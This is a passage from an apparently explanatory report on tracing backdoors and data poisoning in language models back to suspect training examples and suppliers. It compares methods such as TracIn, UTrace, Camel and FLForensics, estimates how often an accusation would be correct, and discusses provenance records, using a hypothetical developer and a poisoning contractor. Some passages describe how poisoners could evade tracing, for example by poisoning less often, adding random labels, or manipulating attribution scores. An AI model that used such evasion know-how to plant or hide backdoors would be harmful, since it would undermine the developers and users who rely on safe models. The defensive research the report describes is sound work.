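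Reddy and colleagues filtered nearly a million examples using a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the filtered data made several larger models safer. A developer might therefore be able to use a small model to investigate a large one. In the insecure-code experiments, though, gradients from one model did not always work for another model's answers.

### Why gradient methods work in some studies and fail in others

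In the RepT tests, TracIn did little better than guessing on the backdoor. A year later, mostly the same researchers reported that TracIn was the best method in a backdoor test. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this kind of disagreement to which number researchers choose to represent the bad behaviour, a choice they often make without much thought.

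The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions, each answered with an explanation followed by a letter. In 500 poisoned examples, a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context, and the answer had a correct explanation but a wrong letter. Another 500 examples contained the trigger in a different context and had the right answer. The backdoor worked on 80.9% of triggered questions. The researchers then traced it using four measures of the behaviour: the model's average loss over the whole reply, its average loss over the explanation alone, the logit of the wrong letter (the model's raw score for it), and the margin by which that logit exceeded the logit of the best alternative.

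The table compares TracIn with a simpler method that multiplies the same kinds of gradient but uses only the finished model. A random ranking would score about 0.1.

| Measure of the behaviour | TracIn | Finished model only |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the whole reply | 0.481 | 0.092 |
| Loss on the explanation | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Logit of the wrong letter | 0.872 | 0.221 |
| Margin over other letters | 0.782 | 0.180 |

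The poison changed one letter, so a loss averaged over the whole reply mostly measures words that the poison didn't change. The logit probably also helps because its gradient need not shrink once the model is confident of the wrong letter, whereas the gradient of the loss on that letter becomes small.

Looking at several checkpoints mattered as much as the choice of measure. This fits Hammoudeh and Lowd's explanation that a trained model has little left to learn from the poison. TRAK and LESS also did poorly here, scoring about 0.2 at best. The best measure also depends on the poison. When the researchers corrupted the explanations but not the letters, measuring the loss on the explanation worked better than using the letter.

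Retraining the model without TracIn's top 500 examples tested whether they were responsible for the attack. The attack success rate fell from 80.9% to 5.3%, almost the same as after removing exactly the 500 poisoned examples (5.0%). TracIn's top 500 also included only 0.1% of the innocent examples that contained the trigger. A method based on the similarity of activations included 21.2% of them in its top 500, twice as many as chance would. RepT uses more information than that method, but this result suggests that RepT needs a similar test.

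Some of the disagreement between methods would remain even if every calculation were exact. In a model simple enough to calculate effects exactly, the researchers ranked the same examples by their effect on the loss and by their effect on the logit. Both rankings were correct, but because they measured different effects, their correlation was only 0.41, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

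For Alder, the right measure depends on how the flaw appears in the code. If the assistant writes a setting that turns the check off, the investigator can measure the logit of that setting. If the check is simply missing, no single token represents the flaw. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works in this case. The investigator has the model answer the request several times, has another model score how strongly each answer shows the bad behaviour, and traces the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring answers.

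Approximation error is a separate problem. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on 400 random subsets of a dataset and checked how well four methods predicted the effect on 50 test passages. Predictions from MAGIC, which works backwards through every step of the training run, had a correlation of 0.98 with the real results. The correlation was 0.39 for SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments, and 0.26 for a common version of influence functions. It was 0.18 for TrackStar, which compresses its gradients and scales best to large datasets.

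*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) identifies one reason for such errors. Ordinary influence functions ignore how removing an example changes the Hessian, so they tend to underestimate the effect of removing data when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. For logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, the correction is to divide the score by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ measures how much the fit depends on example i alone. If hᵢ is 0.9, the ordinary score is ten times too small. The corrected score worked much better than the ordinary one on a mislabelled image that the researchers planted, but they tested it only on classifiers far simpler than a language model.

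An attribution method may still find poison even if its scores correlate poorly with the results of retraining. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes tests of whether scores predict retraining from tests of whether known supporting examples rank first. An investigator mostly needs a method that does well on the second kind of test, and one that ranks ordinary examples poorly might still put a strong backdoor's examples at the top.

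A high score can also mislead. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that it may come from some other feature that the training example and the bad output share. In Alder's case, a good pair might rank high because it uses the same networking library. Even a correct score measures how much an example contributed to the output, not whether the example was poisoned. Some of Clarke and colleagues' backdoors needed clean data to work, so an exact calculation of influence would have given high scores to clean examples as well as poisoned ones.

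### How a real investigation would differ

Most of these tests used far more poison than a real attacker might need.

| Method tested | Bad examples | All examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleLoRIF (insecure code) | 6,000 | 12,000 | 50% |
| TracIn (science questions) | 500 | 5,000 | 10% |
| RepT (backdoor) | 250 | 5,000 | 5% |
| GAS (handwritten zeros) | 150 | 10,150 | 1.5% |
| CodeTracer (most attacks) | 20 | 80,020 | 0.025% |

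Brook's 100 pairs are 0.02% of Alder's fine-tuning data. Only CodeTracer has a result near that share, and it also has the narrowest use. The low share matters because a larger dataset has more innocent examples that could score high. In the science test, about 237 of TracIn's top 250 examples were poisoned. The other 13 or so were among 4,500 innocent examples, or 0.3% of them. If TracIn did equally well on Alder's 500,000 pairs, it would find about 47 of the 100 Lindqvist pairs along with almost 1,500 innocent ones. Adding up scores by supplier might reveal a pattern that individual scores can't show.

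All of these methods also depend on starting from the right output. In the science test, when Li and colleagues started from answers that did not show the backdoor, such as answers to questions without the trigger, no measure scored above 0.309, and most were near chance. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest a way to look for a bad output when neither a customer nor an audit has found one. A backdoor usually depends on a small group of very influential examples, while an ordinary output has many weak influences. Their system examines a collection of outputs and flags any with an unusual number of strong influences. Alder could run it on past customer requests, but it would find nothing until a request mentioned the Lindqvist guideline.

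Poisoned environments would be harder to trace because the unsafe code would appear only in the model's own attempts during training. Alder would have to record those attempts, along with the task each one came from, for any of these methods to have something to search.

The main obstacle to tracing a behaviour back to pretraining data is compute. Calculating an example's gradient takes about as much work as training on it once, so a single pass over a 10-trillion-token corpus with the full model would take roughly as much compute as pretraining it again. TracIn needs a pass for every checkpoint. A small stand-in model would need far less compute and could replace the full model if its gradients were similar enough.

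Compression makes storage much less of a problem. At 1,680 tokens per document, such a corpus has about 6 billion documents. Full gradients from a 7-billion-parameter model would take up about 170 million terabytes. RepT's signatures for a model of that size are about 14 kilobytes each, so the whole set would take up about 80 terabytes, which a large developer could easily store. Bergson, the software library by Quirke and colleagues, can also avoid storing gradients by comparing each example with a chosen set of bad outputs and keeping only the scores. But each new complaint then requires another pass over the data.

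Checking the results takes additional compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of GPU time to retrain models and confirm what its influence scores suggested.

The largest runs so far have each advanced either model size or accuracy. On size, RepT took about five hours with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and 98.5% of the 100 examples it ranked highest were harmful, compared with 38% for LESS. Reddy and colleagues report that LoRIF, which they simplified, also reached 70 billion parameters. On accuracy, Quirke and colleagues ran MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on 130 million tokens. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the loss on a test of biosecurity knowledge 21 times as much as removing random tokens did.

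The largest published run by amount of data appears to be from 2024, when Tyler Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search more than 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining text. They were looking for the sources of facts rather than poison. A frontier model's corpus is at least 60 times larger, and nobody appears to have published a trace of a planted backdoor through a pretraining corpus of either size.

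## From suspect examples to a named supplier

A TracIn ranking with about 47 Lindqvist pairs among almost 1,500 innocent ones would become more useful if Alder counted the top-ranked pairs by supplier. If ten suppliers had provided equal amounts of the data, each would have about 144 innocent pairs on the list, and Brook would have 47 more, about 191 in total. Each count would typically vary by about 12 by chance, so Brook would stand out.

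In this case it is easier to name the supplier than to find the examples, but that won't always be true. Suppliers differ in size and speciality, so an honest firm that writes a lot of networking code might have more than 144 pairs on the list. Two suppliers might also have delivered the same poison. Naming the wrong supplier is a more serious mistake than flagging the wrong example, since a false accusation could ruin a firm.

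### Scoring a whole supplier

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) scores suppliers instead of examples. It is meant for organisations, such as hospitals, that train a model together without showing each other their data. A cryptographic protocol splits every record between several servers, so no single server can read it. This rules out most ordinary screening and makes tracing problems afterwards more important.

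At 20 to 50 evenly spaced checkpoints during training, UTrace calculates a gradient for every training example, using only the last one or two layers of the model. It compresses each gradient by random projection to 64 numbers or fewer, and stores the results with the model's weights and learning rate at that checkpoint. These records make a later trace possible even if the suppliers have deleted their data or gone out of business. For Alder's 500,000 pairs, 50 checkpoints with 64 four-byte numbers per pair would take up about 6.4 gigabytes, plus the saved copies of the model. A language model might need many more numbers per gradient than the small classifiers in the experiments.

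When someone reports a wrong answer, UTrace calculates the gradient for that answer at each checkpoint and compares it with the stored ones using GAS, the sum of cosines from the frog and aeroplane experiment. Each training example gets one score. The supplier's responsibility score is the average of its k highest example scores:

s = (1/k) × (sum of the supplier's k highest GAS scores)

In the main experiments, k was 32 for images and text and 128 for malware.

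The last step is to set the score above which the system flags a supplier. Rose and colleagues trained models on clean data, traced some of the models' ordinary mistakes, and recorded how high innocent suppliers scored. They then set the threshold so that only 0.1% of these scores would exceed it.

### Why only the highest scores count

Which supplier gets the blame can depend on how the scores are averaged. Suppose supplier A delivered 100,000 examples, of which 50 score 0.8 and the rest score 0. Supplier B delivered 1,000 examples that score 0.01 each, and supplier C delivered ten million that score 0.00001 each.

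| Supplier | Mean of all scores | Sum of all scores | Mean of the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0004 | 40 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.00001 |

The mean ranks B highest, because A's 50 strong examples are averaged with 99,950 harmless ones. The sum ranks C highest, because C delivered so much data. Only the average of the top 50 ranks A highest, and A is the only supplier with any examples closely tied to the bad output.

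But Alder wouldn't know how many poisoned examples to expect. With k set to 5,000, A's score would fall to 0.008 and B would come first again. Rose and colleagues found that the best k varied between attacks. For a simple image backdoor shared between four guilty suppliers, the detection rate fell from nearly 100% at k = 32 to under 40% at k = 64, while a different attack was easiest to detect at k = 256.

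Averaging the top scores is also unfair to large suppliers, because a bigger delivery has more chances to contain high scores by luck. If clean examples' scores follow a bell curve, the top 50 of 1,000 will average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 50 of ten million about 4.6. The UTrace experiments divided the data almost evenly, so they didn't test this. Alder could correct for it by comparing each supplier's average with the averages of random clean samples of the same size.

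### What UTrace caught

Rose and colleagues tested ten attacks on four datasets: small photographs, pictures of clothing, Windows programs to be classified as malicious or safe, and sentences from film reviews. Most tests had ten suppliers, one to four of whom supplied poisoned data. The table shows the share of guilty suppliers that each method flagged in eight of the tests. The last two columns are for the method behind Camel, an earlier system that approximates removing each supplier's data.

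| Data and attack | UTrace, one guilty | UTrace, four guilty | Camel's method, one guilty | Camel's method, four guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, visible patch and false label | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs, false labels on a group of similar images | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Photographs, slight changes aimed at one image | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Photographs, slight changes that plant a trigger | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |
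| Film reviews, a fixed sentence as trigger | 100% | 81.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Film reviews, Biblical style as trigger | 100% | 85.2% | 85.9% | 4.7% |
| Malware, trigger in random features | 32.8% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Malware, trigger in influential features | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 5.9% |

In the tests with ten suppliers, UTrace wrongly flagged at most 0.16% of the innocent ones, while Camel's method wrongly flagged up to 2.5%. UTrace's rate reached 0.4% in one test with 20 suppliers.

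Both methods usually did worse when more suppliers shared the poison. They also did poorly when the attacker altered photographs very slightly and left the labels correct. In the attack aimed at one image, the supplier with the highest UTrace score was guilty every time, even though the threshold caught none of the guilty suppliers when there were four. An investigator can therefore use a ranking to decide where to look first, but it can't show that anyone is guilty, because some supplier ranks first even when all are innocent.

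These attacks used a lot of poison. In the photograph and malware tests, it made up 1% to 5% of all the data, so when only one supplier was guilty, roughly 10% or more of its delivery was poisoned, compared with 0.2% of Brook's. UTrace's use of the top scores should help with such a small share, but the published results don't show how much.

### Removing one supplier at a time

A removal test retrains the model without one supplier's data, so testing 1,000 suppliers would take 1,000 training runs. Camel, a system from Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues' *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*, is designed to trace failures to the responsible party in the same kind of private training without full retraining. For each supplier, it trains the finished model a little further to make its predictions on that supplier's examples uncertain. If this makes the bad output much less likely,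 the supplier is a suspect.

Camel needs an altered model for every supplier, so the computation it requires grows with the number of suppliers. Rose and colleagues estimated that, with the stricter of two cryptographic protocols, preparation on the photographs would take 2,734 hours for Camel and 1,372 for UTrace. Each trace then took 27 seconds with Camel and about three to four minutes with UTrace. Most of this time is spent on cryptography, which Alder wouldn't need because it can read its suppliers' data.

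A more serious weakness of removal tests is that they can fail when poisoned data comes from more than one supplier. Suppose Cole also works for a second annotation firm, Dunn, and gives each firm 100 Lindqvist pairs. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route into fine-tuning data. If a backdoor needs a roughly constant number of examples, two small suppliers could each carry enough. When Alder retrains without one firm's data, the other firm's pairs are still enough to plant the backdoor, so the test clears both Brook and Dunn.

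More accurate retraining doesn't solve this, and Rose and colleagues proved that in an idealised case it can't. If a single model can fit both the clean data and the poisoned data as well as any model could, then the best models are the same for every mixture of the two. Removing one of two identical poisoned deliveries still leaves some poison in the mixture, so perfect training would produce the same backdoor.

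Camel's rough approximation copes with this better than exact retraining, because it trains the model against the poison instead of just leaving the poison out. In another idealised analysis by Rose and colleagues, p is the probability of the bad answer when the trigger is present, f is the share of the poison that came from the supplier under test, and C is the number of possible answers. After Camel's extra training, the probability becomes

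p′ = p + f(1/C − p)

If p is 1, there are ten possible answers, and Brook and Dunn each supplied half the poison, the probability falls from 100% to 55% for Brook. It stays at 100% for an innocent supplier, so Brook looks suspicious even though it supplied only half the poison.

An attacker can weaken this signal by adding random labels to the poison, so that the model never assigns the bad answer a high probability. If p starts at 0.2, removing half the poison lowers it to 0.15, a drop that is easy to miss. When Rose and colleagues built such an attack, Camel's method flagged a lone guilty supplier 22% of the time, while UTrace did so 99.5% of the time.

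In principle, UTrace also handles the Brook and Dunn case well. Once the model is trained, an example's gradient score doesn't depend on how many other suppliers delivered a copy of it, so both firms would score high.

### Testing suppliers in groups

Alder could catch Brook and Dunn by removing suppliers two at a time, but 1,000 suppliers make 499,500 pairs. It would need only 1,000 models if it instead trained each one on trusted data plus a single supplier's delivery. This is the same training as in quarantine, but Alder could now test each model for the known trigger. Brook's and Dunn's models would each fail the test, whatever the other firm had delivered.

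Alder could save more runs by splitting the suppliers into halves, training a model on each half, and repeating this with any half that produces the backdoor. Finding one guilty supplier among 1,000 would take about ten rounds of two runs each. Finding two would take at most about 40 runs if each supplied enough poison to produce the backdoor alone. Alder would also have to repeat some runs, because the same poison can work well in one run and badly in another.

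Adding a supplier's data and removing it can give different answers about who planted a backdoor. If Brook and Dunn each delivered only half the poison needed, adding either delivery alone would not plant the backdoor, but removing either one would prevent it. A removal test can also make an honest supplier look guilty if its clean data activates the backdoor, as clean data did in some of Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Adding that supplier's data alone would not plant the backdoor.

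The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among people who work together, takes every combination of suppliers into account. Alder would consider every order in which the suppliers could be added one at a time. A supplier's share of responsibility is the average rise in the attack success rate when its data is added, across those orders. The table compares the three approaches for two suppliers, assuming the backdoor works either every time or never.

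| Situation | Remove each in turn | Add each alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brook and Dunn each have enough poison | Clears both | Implicates both | 50% each |
| Each has half the poison needed | Implicates both | Clears both | 50% each |
| Brook has the poison, and Dunn's honest data activates it | Implicates both | Clears both | 50% each |

In these cases, the Shapley value always assigns some of the blame to a guilty supplier, but it assigns Dunn half whether or not Dunn is honest.

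Calculating Shapley values also takes a lot of computation. An exact calculation for 20 suppliers needs about a million models, one for each combination of suppliers. Sampling 100 random orders would still take up to 2,000 training runs. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) uses a shortcut for individual examples. It replaces the model with a simple classifier that gives an input the same label as the most similar training examples, with similarity measured by the original model's internal activity. A formula gives the Shapley values for this kind of classifier without any retraining. Alder could add up the values by supplier, but they would describe the simple classifier rather than the original model. The classifier also needs labels, which an assistant's free-form answers don't have.

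### Naming the guilty in federated learning

The most similar well-tested setting is federated learning, where each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the change to the weights. The server can store each update under the client's name before merging the updates. Attribution is harder for Alder because one training batch can contain pairs from many suppliers, but Alder can still calculate a separate gradient for each pair.

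Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, present a system called FLForensics. It gives each client a score

s = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓₜ · gₜ

where gₜ is the client's update at checkpoint t, αₜ is the learning rate, and ∇ℓₜ is the gradient of the loss on the bad output. The score is positive if the client's updates, taken together, made the bad output more likely.

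An honest client can also have a high score. If the attacker wants the model to label a certain picture "bird", honest clients with many bird pictures will push the model in the same direction. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, s′, for an unrelated input with the label "bird". These honest clients score high on both, while malicious clients score high only on the first. The system groups clients with similar pairs of scores, then flags the groups for which s′ is low relative to s.

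Alder could use this idea by scoring its suppliers twice, once for a request that cites the Lindqvist guideline and once for the same request without it. A supplier that specialises in networking code would influence both answers, while Brook's poisoned pairs would mainly influence the answer to the request that cites the guideline.

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics against three attacks on each of five datasets, four of images and one of tweets. Each test had 100 clients, or 40 for one of the image datasets, and 20% of them were malicious. FLForensics made no mistakes in 11 of the 15 combinations. In the others, it wrongly flagged up to 3.8% of honest clients and missed up to 12.5% of malicious ones. Without the second score, it wrongly flagged at least 10% of honest clients in 13 of the 15. The stored checkpoints took up 3 to 22 gigabytes.

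Malicious clients could partly escape detection by attacking less often, but this also weakened the attack. When each malicious client poisoned its update in only a fifth of the rounds on average, FLForensics missed 35% of these clients, and the attack success rate fell from 68% to 20%.

The rule for flagging groups uses the average ratio of s′ to s across all the suspected groups as its cut-off, so at least one group always falls at or below it. An ordinary mistake by the model could therefore lead to an accusation. Jia and colleagues suggest first checking whether the two scores differ enough to indicate an attack. This check correctly classified 48 of 50 attack inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors.

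No published study appears to have named the supplier behind a planted behaviour in a large language model. The closest is UTrace's test on film reviews, in which RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million parameters, classified sentences as positive or negative. An assistant that writes long answers, trained on data from suppliers of very different sizes, would be a much harder test.

### How often an accusation would be right

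Suppose one of Alder's 1,000 suppliers is guilty. A trace flags a guilty supplier 95% of the time and an innocent one 1% of the time. On average it will flag 0.95 guilty suppliers and 9.99 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged supplier is guilty is

0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99) ≈ 9%

The trace is still useful because it narrows 1,000 suspects to about 11, but anyone who treated the flag as proof would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

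With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the target in the UTrace experiments, the chance that a flagged supplier is guilty would rise to about 49%. That chance also depends on the number of suppliers. With one guilty supplier in ten and the original error rates, it would be about 91%. Experiments with ten suppliers therefore make accusations look more reliable than they would be for a developer with hundreds.

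A second test with the same error rates would raise the 9% to about 90% if its errors were independent of the first test's. But two gradient methods probably make many of the same errors. If the second test also flagged half of the innocent suppliers that the first one flagged, the figure would be only 15%.

Disagreement between tests is also hard to interpret. In a simple image classifier, Li and colleagues ranked training examples twice, by the exact effect of removing each one and by the exact effect of giving it extra weight. The two rankings differed even though both were correct. If a supplier has a high gradient score but passes a removal test, it may be innocent, or the two tests may be measuring different things.

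### Evidence for ending a contract or bringing a claim

A 9% chance of guilt is enough for Alder to set Brook's deliveries aside and have someone read the top-ranked pairs. This takes little work and doesn't accuse anyone. It is probably also the best second test, because a human reader's errors differ from those of a gradient calculation. If the reader found a hundred pairs that all cited a non-existent guideline and skipped the certificate check, it would be very hard to find an innocent explanation.

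Before ending the contract, Alder should also retrain without those pairs to confirm that they cause the behaviour. It should check that the files are the ones Brook delivered, which would be easier if the deliveries were signed. It should also give Brook a chance to respond and search its task logs. If the contract lets Alder leave without giving a reason, Alder legally needs less evidence, but Brook's other customers may hear that it left and suspect Brook of wrongdoing.

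A claim for damages needs stronger evidence. Civil courts commonly ask whether the claim is more likely true than not, and a 9% chance falls far short of that. Alder might succeed by showing that Brook broke a specific promise, such as one to check its contractors' work. If Alder alleged deliberate sabotage, it would need evidence of intent, such as messages or payments, because a responsibility score doesn't measure intent. Rose and colleagues warn that false accusations can have legal consequences for innocent data owners, so they emphasize a low false positive rate even though it lets some guilty suppliers escape.

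### Shared sources and false reports

Brook and Dunn might both score high because they bought the same archive from a third company. UTrace would flag both, since it gives identical examples the same score whoever delivered them. That helps when both firms are guilty, but UTrace can't tell whether they conspired or just bought from the same careless broker. Alder would have to ask both firms where the pairs came from and compare the dates. The firm that delivered first isn't necessarily the source, because both may have held the archive for months.

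As with CodeTracer, someone could start a trace with an invented complaint. Rose and colleagues assume that people who report bad outputs are honest, but acknowledge that a malicious user might try to incriminate a supplier.

Lycklama, Viand and colleagues address this with Arc, a system that gives users a cryptographic receipt with every answer. The receipt ties the request and the answer to a particular model and to fingerprints of its training data. An audit requires a valid receipt, so a user can't start one with an invented answer. Arc also identifies a supplier that submits different data to the audit from what it supplied for training.

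A receipt proves that the model gave the answer, but someone may have written the request to provoke it. A competitor of Brook could ask Alder's assistant for unsafe code in the style of Brook's contractors and then report the result. Jia and colleagues leave deliberately crafted inputs to future work. Alder can partly protect Brook by trying to reproduce the behaviour with its own requests before it starts a trace. If the unsafe code appears only with the reporter's exact wording, Alder should suspect the reporter as well as the suppliers.

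### Suppliers that manipulate their scores

Some proposals for shared training would pay participants according to how much their data improves the model, which gives them a reason to manipulate the measurement. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that one participant can manipulate it without making the model noticeably worse. The experiments used federated learning with image classifiers, usually with ten participants. The dishonest participant mixed its real data with a small amount of artificial data designed to score highly.

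Before the manipulation, this participant ranked last under a Shapley-style score. Afterwards it ranked between second and seventh in all nine combinations of dataset and model. In one case its share of the credit rose from 5% to 17%. The manipulation also changed the honest participants' shares, most of which fell. The effect on the model's accuracy ranged from a 4-point drop to a 7-point gain, so a developer watching only accuracy would have had little reason to suspect sabotage. A standard filter for unusual updates almost never flagged the participant. The manipulation also worked when the score was calculated by leaving out one participant at a time.

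A poisoner would want the opposite result, a low score for a bad output. Gao, Hui and colleagues didn't test that. Their participant could also shape its own updates to the model, whereas Brook controls only the examples it delivers. Still, a supplier that can make its data look more valuable than it is might also learn to lower its data's score for a bad output.

Rose and colleagues suggest one way this might happen. UTrace relies on poisoned examples pushing the model in the same direction as training on the bad output would. An attacker might write examples that change how the model represents its inputs, so that the bad behaviour follows indirectly and the gradients don't match. Nobody appears to have built such an attack, and a supplier would have to design it without access to Alder's model or checkpoints.

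## The case for provenance records

If every pair in Alder's training data had kept a reliable supplier label since it arrived, looking up who delivered the 100 Lindqvist pairs would take seconds. On this view, attribution is mostly record-keeping, and developers need gradient scores and repeated retraining to find a supplier only because they mixed their data without labels.

Cybersecurity agencies are the most prominent advocates of better records. *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies, and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends a signed database that records where data came from and every later change, partly to help identify the source of maliciously modified data. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, supports keeping such records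 because developers will probably discover poison only after training, if at all, and by then they can't reconstruct where the data came from. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, from Microsoft, proposes cryptographic records as an alternative to using machine learning to detect poison.

The argument holds only if somebody finds, or at least suspects, the poisoned examples, because a provenance label doesn't show whether a pair is bad. The label also has to be accurate and still attached when Alder needs it.

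### Signing a delivery

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

Brook computes a hash for each of its 50,000 pairs and lists the hashes with the date and a code for the worker who wrote each pair. It then signs the list with a private key. Anyone who has Brook's public key can check the signature, so Brook can't easily deny that it delivered a pair on the list. *Sentry* (2025) describes a similar format for datasets and models, in which a signed statement lists the files and their hashes, and a public log helps others verify the signature.

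Alder then has to store the list where nobody can alter it unnoticed. In an append-only log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry would make every later one wrong. Alder could still rewrite the entire log, so it should regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the company.

A dispute may require Alder to prove that one pair was in the delivery without showing the rest to a court or a competitor. A Merkle tree makes this possible. It hashes the 50,000 hashes two at a time, then repeats this with the results until one hash is left, which Brook signs. Alder can then prove that the pair was in the delivery by showing the pair and about 16 other hashes, which total roughly 500 bytes.

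What all this can reveal depends on when the poison got in.

| What happened | Does the signature check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Cole wrote bad pairs and Brook signed them | No |
| An intruder edited Brook's files before Brook signed | No, unless Brook had hashed each worker's files earlier |
| Someone changed the files on the way to Alder | Yes |
| An Alder employee changed the stored copy | Yes, if the employee couldn't also change the list |

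NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, warns that hashes and signatures check data only against the source and do not cover changes made before publication. A valid signature on Cole's pairs is still useful for attribution because it shows that Brook delivered them, even though it doesn't show that they are safe.

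### Hashes for web pages

The same method protects datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. When making the list, the publisher includes a hash of the contents at each address. A developer who later downloads the contents computes the hashes again and discards anything that doesn't match. This prevents someone who buys an expired domain from slipping new images into the dataset.

The check discards a lot of good data too. Carlini and colleagues tested it on a collection of 3.3 million captioned images from 2018. By 2023, about 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash. Resizing an image or saving it in another format changes its hash, so most of the other 1.8 million were probably harmless. A looser kind of hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool it.

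A hash also doesn't help if the page was already bad when the publisher indexed it, because every developer who checks the hash then receives the same bad page. A malicious Wikipedia edit timed to land just before a snapshot passes the check because the hash is computed from the edited version. Delay works better against such edits. NSA and its partners suggest that Wikipedia copy its articles in a random order, or freeze edits long enough for reviewers to check them before it releases the snapshot.

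A general web crawl has no trusted original to hash. For such data, the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the two appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites. For text, however, this rule would discard anything that only one site had published, and such unique material is often the reason to crawl a specialised site.

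For scraped data, ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as the page's address, and the date and time of collection. Suppose a security researcher reports that intruders controlled a programming site from 3 to 9 May. If Alder recorded both the address and the time, it can check whether it copied any pages from the site that week. Without the time, it would have to suspect everything it ever took from the site, and without either record, it couldn't tell whether the report concerned its data.

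### Following one pair through the pipeline

The label has to survive everything Alder does to the data between delivery and training. Suppose one of Cole's pairs is number 31,407 on Brook's signed list.

Alder first cleans the text by removing stray formatting. This changes the hash, so the pair no longer matches anything Brook signed. Alder follows the agencies' guidance by storing the cleaned pair as a new entry, documenting the change, and having whoever made the change sign it. The chain of entries then leads from the cleaned pair back to number 31,407.

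The next step is deduplication, which removes repeated text. If Dunn delivered the same pair, an ordinary program keeps one copy and deletes the other, along with its label. If the surviving copy is Dunn's, Alder's records will list only Dunn. The program should attach both labels to the copy it keeps. With near-duplicates, it should also keep the deleted versions, because small differences in wording may show which one came first.

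Rewriting does more damage to provenance. Alder might have a language model paraphrase Brook's answers, or write new pairs using old ones as examples. A pipeline that keeps poor records would label the results "synthetic" and name only the model as their source. Listing every pair given to the model would be better, but even that list soon becomes useless for singling out a supplier. Suppose the model is given five randomly chosen pairs each time it writes a new one, and Brook supplied 10% of the originals. About 41% of the new pairs will have at least one of Brook's among their sources. If Alder repeats the process using the new pairs as examples, each result will have up to 25 original sources, and about 93% of the results will trace back partly to Brook, as they will to any other supplier of Brook's size.

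The records also can't show which source introduced a hidden preference. Draganov and colleagues found that a model that has learned such a preference can pass it on in text that doesn't mention it. If Alder trained the rewriting model on all its suppliers' data, a complete record of the model's output would list every supplier.

Mixing and shuffling are easier to handle. Alder only needs to keep a supplier number beside each document and save the order in which training used the documents. For a corpus of 6 billion documents, a four-byte supplier number for each would take 24 gigabytes, and a 32-byte hash for each about 190 gigabytes. Either is tiny compared with the corpus. It is harder to make every program in the pipeline preserve the numbers, including the one that joins short documents into long training sequences.

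For reinforcement learning, Alder would have to label each of the model's saved attempts with the task, grader version and vendor. Otherwise, when Alder's engineers reuse those attempts, any unsafe code in them will appear to be Alder's own work.

Even if nothing goes wrong inside Alder, the label identifies only Brook, the last party to handle the data. It doesn't show whether Brook's own workers wrote the data or Brook bought it from someone else. Alder has at most a worker code for the author, and only Brook can match that code to a person.

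The worker codes can still help narrow down the source. If all 100 bad pairs carry one code out of several hundred, that worker's account is the obvious place to look. If the pairs are spread over 60 codes, a conspiracy among the workers is unlikely. An intruder may have edited finished files, or Brook may have given all its workers the same bad instructions. Even a single code only identifies an account, not the person who used it. Cole could have borrowed a colleague's login or lost control of his own.

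### Using the labels to look for poison

Provenance records can identify a supplier after an attack, and they can also help find poison before deployment. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017). An attacker can usually compromise only some sources, such as a few sensors or user accounts, so the bad examples should share an origin. The method groups the data by source, trains the model with and without each group, and discards any group whose removal makes the model more accurate on trusted test data.

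A version of the method for developers without trusted data splits each source's data at random, using half for training and half for testing. When it tests a source, it removes that source's data from both halves, because otherwise a dishonest source could influence its own evaluation. Baracaldo and colleagues illustrated this with 200 honest points and 30 poisoned ones. Removing the poisoned points only from training lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poisoned test points now counted as mistakes. Removing them from both halves raised it to 93%, which correctly identified the source as poisoned.

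They tested the version that uses trusted data on simple classifiers, with simulated devices as the sources. Each compromised device sent only poisoned data, and each honest device sent none. The table gives the average accuracy of the resulting classifiers in one set of tests.

| Points per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Provenance method | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
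| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 30% | 50.0% | 66.5% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
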